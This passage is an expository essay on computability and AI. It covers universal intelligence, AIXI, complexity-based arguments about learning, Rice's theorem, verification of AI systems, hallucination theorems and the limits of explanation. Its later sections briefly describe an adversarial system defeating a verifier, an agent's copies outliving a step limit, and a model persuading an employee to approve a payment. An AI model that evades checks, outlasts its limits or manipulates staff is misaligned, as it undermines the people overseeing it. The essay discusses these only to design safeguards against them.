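Jaeger ties intelligence to living bodies, but some AI theorists define it without mentioning bodies, brains or people. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known of these definitions in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they include every environment that a Turing machine can simulate.

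### Scoring an agent in every computable environment

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to work out what brings reward. Its overall score is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
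- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a universal Turing machine chosen in advance, the "reference machine".
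- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of description.
- Υ is the agent's "universal intelligence".

For a small example, suppose there are only two environments. Both have two buttons and a stake that halves each round, from 1/2 in round 1 to 1/4 in round 2 and so on. In the alternation game, the agent wins the round's stake whenever it presses a different button from the last one. In the slide game, the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. One button lets it rest there, which pays a sixteenth of the stake. The other makes it climb, which pays nothing, but in the next round it slides down and wins the full stake. Suppose the alternation game takes 3 bits to describe and the slide game takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) Ignoring the rounds spent on learning the rules, three agents would score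 as follows:

| Agent | Reward from alternation | Reward from slide | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses "climb" | 0 | 1/3 | 0.010 |
| Looks only at the next reward | 1/2 | 1/16 | 0.064 |
| Plans ahead | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.073 |

The agent that always climbs plays the slide game perfectly but still comes last, because it fails the simpler game. A chess computer scores very low for a similar reason. It can only play chess, which takes a fairly long program to describe.

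The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those numbers, but it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for expecting 10, even though simple guesses sometimes fail. They imagine someone who offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and hands over each note if you say yes. By the thirteenth note, saying yes is clearly the intelligent choice, even if the person secretly plans to shoot you if you do.

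*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights are indeed a choice. Legg and Hutter need them to make an infinite sum finite, but other weights would also do that, and nothing guarantees that an agent will mostly meet simple environments.

### Solomonoff induction

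An agent with a high score has to learn quickly in environments it has never seen. The ideal method of learning for this purpose comes from Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. Imagine writing a program for a universal machine by tossing a coin for each bit. Any particular program of length |p| comes up with probability 2^(−|p|). The probability that the machine's output begins with a string *x* is then

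P(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum covers every program whose output begins with *x*. To predict the next bit, we compare P(*x*0) with P(*x*1).

Suppose the data so far are 01010101. A 12-bit program might print 01 forever, and a 22-bit program might print 01010101 followed by endless 1s. The shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only two programs, the next bit would be 0 with 99.9% probability.

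*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (Özkural, 2011) gives a limit on the total error of these predictions. If a computable rule generates the data, perhaps with some randomness, the squared errors of all the predictions add up on average to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for that rule. If that program is 400 bits long, the average total is at most about 139, however long the data continue. Giving a 50% chance to an event that is certain to happen adds 0.25 to the total, so the limit allows about 550 errors of that size.

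Özkural concludes that Solomonoff found the axioms of AI, the first of which is that an AI must possess a universal computer. This is the strongest form of the claim that general intelligence requires universal computation. The axiom is reasonable if the goal is to learn every computable pattern, which is what Solomonoff induction does. But it doesn't follow that a system needs a universal computer to learn everything people can learn. Özkural accepts that experiments may show that more restricted models are enough.

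No program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. To calculate P(*x*), it would have to determine which programs eventually print *x*, and some programs run forever without printing anything more. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimate of P(*x*) will rise towards the true value, but it can't in general calculate how far below that value the estimate still is.

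Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable too. Suppose a program could calculate it for any string. We could then use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. This second program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print.

### AIXI, an ideal that no program can match

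Hutter's agent AIXI uses Solomonoff's method to choose actions. In each round it does the following:

1. It considers every program that could be its environment, giving more weight to short programs and to those that predicted its past observations well.
2. It calculates the total future reward that each possible plan would bring on average across these programs.
3. It takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens and starts again.

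AIXI has the highest possible value of Υ, but no computer can run it. A simple argument about prediction shows that this limit isn't specific to Hutter's design. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can write a contrarian program that runs the predictor at each step and outputs the opposite bit. The contrarian's sequence is computable, but the predictor gets every bit wrong. Solomonoff induction makes only a finite number of mistakes on the same sequence, so no program can match it across all computable sequences. Although the environments in Legg and Hutter's definition are all computable, the agent that does best across them has to be uncomputable.

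If human intelligence is computable, a contrarian exists for every person as well. But a person's contrarian has to contain a simulation of that person, which would make its description so long that its weight in Υ would be practically zero.

For the same reason, a very high score doesn't require a Turing-complete agent. The weights add up to at most 1, so the environments outside some finite set have a combined weight below one thousandth. The total reward in each environment within that set is also limited, so after enough rounds less than a thousandth is left to win. A finite table that copied AIXI's actions for those rounds would score within about two thousandths of the maximum. Nobody could build the table, and no general method could find its entries. But its existence in principle shows that even under a definition of intelligence based on Turing machines, universality is necessary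 only for a perfect score, if at all.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, measured how far AIXI is from being computable. They think an ideal agent can guide research only if it is computable in the limit, meaning that a program's successive guesses eventually settle on the right action. AIXI as usually defined is not computable in the limit, partly because two actions may have exactly the same value, and a program that keeps improving its estimates may never establish whether they are tied or one is slightly better. Leike and Hutter obtain a version that is computable in the limit by accepting any action whose value is within a chosen margin of the best and by changing how the agent values the distant future.

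No program can calculate the score exactly either, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the score is computable only in the limit, which makes a practical intelligence test hard to build. Any real test can use only a finite sample of environments.

### AIXItl and the price of trying everything

Hutter also designed a computable version called AIXItl, where *t* is a time limit and *l* a limit on program length. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains that the idea is to run every program of up to *l* bits for up to *t* steps in each round and use the best output.

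AIXItl still has to select the best output. Each program therefore outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will bring. A bad program could be selected because its estimate is too high, so AIXItl first searches all formal proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their own value. In each round, it takes the action of the remaining program with the highest estimate. AIXItl is then at least as good, by Hutter's measure, as any program within the two limits that has such a proof.

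According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, the time for each round is of order

*t* · 2^*l*

AIXItl must also search for proofs, which takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proofs, but the number of programs is the main problem. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, which is only enough to store about 12 characters of text. If each one ran for a millionth of a second, AIXItl would take 40 million billion years to choose one action. A language model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, counted as a program, is at least 128 billion bits long. The number of programs of that length has about 39 billion digits.

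Solomonoff knew that blind search was hopeless and suggested reusing parts of earlier solutions. If the solution to a new problem takes 40 bits to describe from scratch but only 15 bits given an old solution, the search becomes up to 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times faster. Özkural tested the idea on six simple problems. One was to find a program for the fourth power of a number, and his system found one that applies a squaring function twice. Solving all six took 245 seconds with reuse and 7,150 seconds without it. These programs are tiny, though, and reuse helps only if later problems resemble earlier ones.

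### The choice of reference machine

The score also depends on the reference machine. Any program for one universal machine runs on another if we put a translator in front of it, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to the shortest description. *Universal Intelligence* therefore treats Kolmogorov complexity as nearly independent of the machine, which is fair for very long strings. But in the formula for Υ, each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a translator of only 100 bits could change the weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

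With a poor choice of machine, Solomonoff induction makes only a limited number of extra errors before the data correct it. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee. AIXI's actions determine what it observes, so a bad initial belief can stop it from taking the actions that would prove the belief wrong.

Their main example is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any computable way of behaving, such as always pressing the left button. The reference machine gives 99% of the weight to an environment that works normally as long as the agent presses left, but gives no further reward once the agent presses right. The other 1% goes to the normal mixture of environments. While AIXI presses left, both possibilities predict the same observations, so the 99% never changes. Pressing right can bring at most 1% of the maximum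 reward on average, so AIXI will keep pressing left as long as it expects that to bring more than 1%, even if the right button would in fact bring far more reward.

We can do the same for any other computable behaviour. For any computable agent, we can choose a machine on which it scores as close as we like to the maximum. AIXI built for one machine can also score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

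These machines are contrived, but excluding them requires a definition of a natural machine, and Leike and Hutter report that attempts to find one have not succeeded. They suggest making the agent explore more than its beliefs recommend, which helps it escape from a bad start. But this changes AIXI, so it doesn't support the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent in any absolute sense.

Computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett makes the more general criticism that theories like AIXI ascribe intelligence to software as if it existed apart from the machine that runs it. He calls this "computational dualism", after the old division between mind and body. A program does nothing until something interprets it, and different interpreters can make the same program behave differently. Bennett would instead treat the whole agent, including its hardware, as part of its environment. His criticism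 is a good reason to distrust claims that software is optimal everywhere. It matters less when we compare complete systems, since whether a robot finds its way out of a building, for example, already depends on both its hardware and its software.

### Why cost matters more than computability

AIXItl is computable, but it requires too much computation for anyone to ever run it on an interesting problem. Scott Aaronson argues, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, that how fast the resources needed to solve a problem grow is often more informative to philosophers than whether the problem is computable. One of his examples concerns knowledge. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has almost 13 million digits. A short program that tries one number after another would find the next prime, yet nobody would say that mathematicians knew it.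 The natural explanation is that they had a fast way to produce the digits of the first number but not of the second. Both numbers are computable, so computability theory doesn't capture this difference.

In *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, Šekrst and Skansi (2021) make a similar case using the example of a conference. The organisers must choose 100 of 400 philosophers without including any pair on a list of those who refuse to share accommodation. They put the number of possible groups at 3 × 10²⁷, but it is about 2 × 10⁹⁶, which makes their point much stronger. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ groups a second would need about 7 × 10⁷⁰ years to check them all. Checking one proposed group is easy, since it contains only 4,950 pairs.

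NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a correct "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Choosing compatible guests is NP-hard in general. Almost all experts believe NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, though nobody has proved it.

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij applies this to the mind. People recognise faces, understand sentences and make plans within seconds, using a brain of limited size and speed. Her 2008 article "The Tractable Cognition Thesis" examines the view that a theory of such an ability must therefore describe something tractable. One theory holds that people decide what to believe by finding the most coherent way to accept some claims and reject others. With 60 claims there are 2⁶⁰ combinations, and comparing a billion a second would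 take about 37 years. The general problem is NP-hard, so under the thesis the theory can't be right as it stands.

Tractability usually means polynomial time, but van Rooij thinks this is too strict. A problem may be hard only because of one feature that stays small in everyday life. If the time grows as 2^*k* · *n*, where *n* is the number of claims and *k* is the number of conflicts among them, 1,000 claims with 10 conflicts take only about a million steps. She proposes that human abilities should only have to be tractable when such features are small.

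This constrains the theory of mind much more tightly than the Church–Turing thesis does. It also partly supports LeCun's complaint about efficiency, because no system can be fast at every computable task. The same limit applies to brains, which can only do quickly what is tractable for them.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

An ability that takes little computation to use can still take a very large amount to find. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that this is true of human intelligence. They accept that thinking is computation but argue that nobody can feasibly create a human-like mind by training a system on human data.

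They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has ideal conditions. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. A suitable program also exists and runs fast. Her problem, "AI-by-Learning", is as follows:

- She has a limit on the size of the program and an unlimited supply of examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it.
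- She must find a program within the size limit that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than random choice would.

Formally, the program A must satisfy

Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B_*s*] ≥ |B_*s*| / |B| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation written as *n* bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_*s* contains the behaviours people might show in that situation. If 8 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 0.8% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to beat that by a small margin, ε(*n*). The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but only polynomially. Her method is allowed to fail on most attempts.

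To show that this modest task is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use another problem, "Perfect-vs-Chance". The input is strings of *n* bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and the task is to decide which of two cases holds, given that one of them must. Either some efficient program below a given size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that, given standard assumptions, telling these cases apart is intractable, even though it looks easy.

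The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours.
3. Run Ingenia's method on these examples several times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, her method will very probably have found one that beats guessing. If no program beats guessing, the best one will fail the test.
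5. The test therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. So Ingenia's method can't exist.

The theorem doesn't depend on Turing-completeness. It holds even if Ingenia considers only programs as weak as finite automata, so a more powerful kind of machine would not help her.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", wrong in exponentially many situations however well they do on tests. They argue that building one ability at a time won't work either, because if engineers could then combine the parts quickly, they would have a fast solution to the whole problem.

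### Which data the theorem covers

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in the step that treats strings as situations and labels as behaviours. Ingenia needs a method that works on examples of human behaviour. The proof requires one that works on any examples a fast program could generate, including the artificial ones in Perfect-vs-Chance, on which a method that is excellent for human behaviour could be useless.

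To show what goes wrong in the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same steps would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even show that no one can feasibly train a program to tell dark images from bright ones.

This objection succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that Perfect-vs-Chance has no special connection to human cognition. They proved that no fast method can learn every pattern that some fast program could produce, and computer scientists have known versions of that result since the 1980s. A hard general problem can have many easy cases. For example, deciding whether a logical formula can be made true is NP-hard in general but easy if the formula consists of conditions with only two variables each.

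Repairing the proof would require showing that human behaviour contains patterns too hard to learn, and that requires a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. One could try the premise that Mikolov and colleagues relied on, that people can carry out any algorithm. A person with pencil and paper could follow an algorithm that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody could work out the rule from examples. Guerzhoy replies that the rule might be easy to learn if the data included people's written working. If someone encrypts messages with a secret random key, no learner can predict the result, but that failure hardly shows a lack of human-like intelligence.

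A repaired proof would also have to account for the built-in biases of particular learners. Networks designed for images learn from photographs much more easily than a blind search would, and a learner could suit human behaviour in the same way. Guerzhoy argues only that the theorem leaves open whether such a learner exists.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. That June, van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that engineers build AI systems in hours, months or years, not millennia or eons, so existing systems can't realistically have the general abilities of people. This follows only if learning human-like behaviour takes far longer than a few years, which the theorem doesn't establish.

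Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, finds that many doubts about language models are about what they can learn from a feasible amount of data, even when they sound like doubts about what is computable. He also argues against the view that producing human-level language is intractable for any physical process. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced people. If doing so was intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or NP-hard problems are easier than almost everyone believes. This is good evidence that human-level intelligence can arise with finite, physically possible resources. But evolution had billions of years and didn't learn from records of human behaviour, so we can't use the argument to estimate how much data or computing a training run would need.

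## What undecidability means for designing and checking AI systems

Unlike the ideal agents of Solomonoff and Hutter, which are uncomputable, real AI systems are ordinary programs. Their designers want to know in advance how they will behave, but a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 limits how far anyone can automate checks of a program's behavior.

Rice's theorem shows that no single program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as ever sending an email. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

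The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program ever sends an email. Take any program *a* and any input *i*, and write a new program T that does two things:

1. It simulates *a* on *i*, without sending any emails that *a* tries to send.
2. If the simulation finishes, it sends one email.

T sends an email exactly when *a* halts on *i*. Running the checker on T would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Similar constructions work for every other non-trivial property.

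As with the halting problem, people can still prove things about a particular program. For example, the adding machine in the first section always stops, however long the number is, because at each step it either stops or moves one cell to the left, and it stops at the first blank cell if it hasn't stopped already.

A checker can also avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes answering "don't know". For example, it could approve every program that contains no instruction for sending email and answer "don't know" for the rest. It would fail to approve many harmless programs, but it would never approve one that sends an email.

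### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume people have already written down what they want as a "judge", a program that takes an AI system's input and output and accepts or rejects the output. They show that no verifier can decide, for every AI system, whether the judge would accept all of that system's outputs. An adversarial system could run a copy of the verifier on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

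Their solution is to build systems from parts already proven to have a desired property, most importantly halting, and to combine the parts only in ways that preserve it. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of work, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, one could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and show each output to the judge. But even for black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, that would take about 10²³⁶ runs.

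It takes less work to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any rejected output with a safe default. Every output then passes the judge, provided the network and the judge both halt.

Agents complicate this, because a model that stops after every reply can still run forever inside a loop. A judge that sees one reply at a time may also miss harm that several replies do together. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a reward that falls with time,

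U(*t*, *s*) = R(*s*) − C(*t*)

where R(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and C(*t*) is a cost that eventually exceeds every possible reward. This is much weaker than the counter. It gives the system a reason to stop only if the system really pursues U, and whether a system pursues its intended objective is what the verifier could not decide.

Melo and colleagues also say that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable, but halting alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run program *a* for *n* steps, and output 1 if *a* has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. It halts for every *n*, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 would solve the halting problem for *a*. A fixed limit on steps does make such questions decidable, because a system that takes at most a million steps can read at most a million symbols, which leaves finitely many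 cases. There may still be far too many to check. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable number, but a computer that checked a billion cases a second would need 38 million years to check that many.

They acknowledge that a halting system may still be misaligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. A judge for "never deceive the user" would have to work out what the user believes and what is true. Developers can train another neural network to do this, as they do for some content filters, but then someone has to verify that network.

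*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from Gödel's and Turing's theorems: any AI system expressive enough for AGI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. This confuses what a system could be programmed to do with what a particular program does. A laptop can run programs whose behaviour nobody can predict, but engineers still prove facts about other programs that run on it.

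### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification means writing a proof that a program has a stated property, in a language that lets a computer check every step. This used to take an enormous amount of work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

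AI can reduce this work because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, since a small proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. This arrangement is consistent with Rice's theorem because the model isn't guaranteed to find a proof for every correct program.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that this works on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, though such tests can't show that there are none.

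*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes how researchers restated the expected result of each existing test as a mathematical property: whatever the input, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way.

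The guarantee covers only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, so a larger file could still crash a verified program. Testing could never cover all the smaller inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. The proofs also assume a program with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs, or even that the libraries give the right answers. Claude failed to verify some programs, so Anthropic is publishing their specifications without proofs.

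Proofs can cover more ambitious properties than not crashing. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents verified key security properties of the Signal messaging protocol in the machine code of its standard implementation. Nobody needs to read the roughly 6.5 million lines of proofs, but people do have to trust about 26,000 lines that state the desired properties and describe how the processor behaves.

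A mistake in those lines would get past the proof checker. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

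### From ordinary code to neural networks

Engineers could use the same methods to prove that the program that runs a language model never crashes and that it multiplies matrices correctly. The proof would hold for any weights, including those of a model trained to deceive, so it would not show whether the model's answers are true or harmless.

Proving something about the answers requires reasoning about the weights. This is easy for a single artificial neuron. If a neuron computes 0.5*x* − 0.25*y* + 1 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, one line of arithmetic shows that its output must lie between 0.75 and 1.5 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

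Passing such ranges from layer to layer soon makes them too wide. Suppose two neurons always output the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the ranges has to allow anything from −1 to 1, because it doesn't record that the two values are equal. More exact methods track such connections, but the number of cases can double with each neuron that has an on-off response. With 300 such neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and large language models have millions of neurons.

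Specifying what to prove is an even bigger obstacle. "Does not crash" means much the same thing for all 123 libraries and can be written as a short formal statement. But nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer, so even with a perfect method of proof, we would have no suitable statement to prove.

### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Other theorems based on computability also show limits on what AI systems can do. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, represent the truth as a computable function *f* that gives one right answer to each question. They say a model hallucinates if, however many training examples it has seen, it still gets at least one question wrong.

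Their proof works like the contrarian program in the previous section. They list the versions of the model after 0, 1, 2 and more training examples, and choose *f* so that its answer to question *k* differs from version *k*'s answer. A small case looks like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 answers | yes | no | no |
| Version 1 answers | yes | yes | no |
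| Version 2 answers | no | yes | no |
| Truth according to *f* | no | no | yes |

Every version gets at least one question wrong. A stronger construction makes every version wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof is correct, and it shows that no training procedure can learn every computable function. But *f* is an artificial truth constructed from the model's own answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate too, because their formal world is part of the real world. This doesn't follow, since real facts, such as the capital of France, don't change to contradict a model. They also list problems that would take any existing model too long, such as writing out all 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. Those limits are real, but a model that declines such a task isn't hallucinating in the ordinary sense.

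Like the contrarian, the theorem applies to people too if human thinking is computable. It therefore gives no reason to trust people more than models, although Xu and colleagues recommend human control of safety-critical decisions. They also say that the theorem doesn't apply to models with search engines, calculators or other sources of information about *f*. Such tools help with real questions, but a model with a fixed set of computable tools is still a program, so it gives wrong answers for some other *f*.

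Xu and colleagues argue that saying "I don't know" doesn't prevent errors unless the model never answers a new question, because any answer it gives is wrong for some *f*. When the truth is fixed, however, abstaining can prevent them. For example, a system could answer questions in arithmetic only when Lean accepts a proof, and otherwise say that it doesn't know. If Lean's axioms are sound, the system will never assert a falsehood. Gödel's theorem implies only that it will leave some questions unanswered. Outside mathematics such checkers are rare, so a model has to estimate how reliable its own answers are, and its estimates can be wrong.

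*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that infinitely many errors can still be rare. Suppose 99.999% of the questions people ask are shorter than 10,000 words. A model that answered all of those correctly would make at most one error per 100,000 questions on average, even if it got every longer question wrong.

### Complete explanations and short ones

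Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all be true: the AI system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is simple enough for people to understand. An explanation is completely faithful if a computer could use it to recover the probability of every possible output. Understanding is hard to define, so they use the fact that people can only understand explanations that are reasonably short.

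For a question *x* with the right answer *y*, they prove that

−log₂ Q(*y*|*x*) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(*y*|*x*) + *c*

Here Q(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the system gives the right answer, ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits, C(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the system or the question. This holds because a faithful explanation reveals the probabilities, which let a standard code store *y* in about −log₂ Q(*y*|*x*) bits. The explanation and the encoded *y* together make a program that produces *y* from *x*, so their combined length can't be much less than C(*y*|*x*).

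For a single text reply, this requires only a short explanation. If the shortest program for the right answer has 5,000 bits and the system gives that answer with probability 1/1,024, the first term is 10 bits and, ignoring the constant, the explanation needs nearly 5,000 bits. That is about 700 characters, which a person can read in a minute. The required length is never much greater than the length of the answer, because a program can contain the answer.

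The same reasoning restricts a single explanation of everything a system does much more severely. Suppose a system reliably knows a million unrelated facts, each of which takes 20 bits to specify. A complete explanation of its answers must contain all 20 million bits, or about half a million words. This also applies to people, since a complete account of what a well-read person would say must include what they remember from their reading.

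Accepting an incomplete explanation is more helpful than making a system simple enough to explain completely. A system that answered "I don't know" to everything could be explained completely in one line, but it would be useless. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will leave something out. An incomplete explanation can still be exact. The proofs about the 123 libraries, for example, establish one property with certainty, given their assumptions, without describing anything else the programs do.

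### Where to put the limits

Designers can divide a system so that its most important guarantees depend on only a small part of it. For example, in an agent that pays a company's invoices, a language model can read each invoice and propose a payment, and a short, separate program can check the proposal before it reaches the bank.

| Design choice | In the payment agent | What engineers could prove | What remains uncertain |
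|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit | The agent stops after 1,000 calls to the model | Every run ends | Whether it finishes the job |
| Restricted language for critical parts | The payment checker is written in a language in which every program halts | No payment exceeds £10,000 or goes to an unapproved account | Whether the invoice is genuine |
| General computation confined to tools | Code that the model writes runs in a sealed environment with limited time and memory | That code cannot contact the bank | Whether its results are right |

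The step limit has to cover every program that the agent starts, or a copy of the agent could keep running after the original stops. Each call also needs its own time limit, because a call that never returned would keep the counter from reaching 1,000. Stopping is useful only if it leaves things in a safe state. Leaving an invoice unpaid is safe because it can wait until morning, but stopping an autopilot in the middle of a landing is not.

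A language like Turner's suits the payment checker because the checker doesn't need unlimited computation. Guaranteed halting doesn't make every property decidable, as the program that runs *a* for *n* steps shows, so it also helps to keep the checker short.

With tools, the agent is still programmable, since it can write and run any program that finishes within the limits. Like the universal machine with a step limit, it still has everything that general intelligence of human breadth requires, as long as the limits are high enough for the work.

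The guarantees don't cover what people do in response to the model's writing. The checker can block a payment to an unapproved account, but it can't stop the model from persuading an employee to approve that account.
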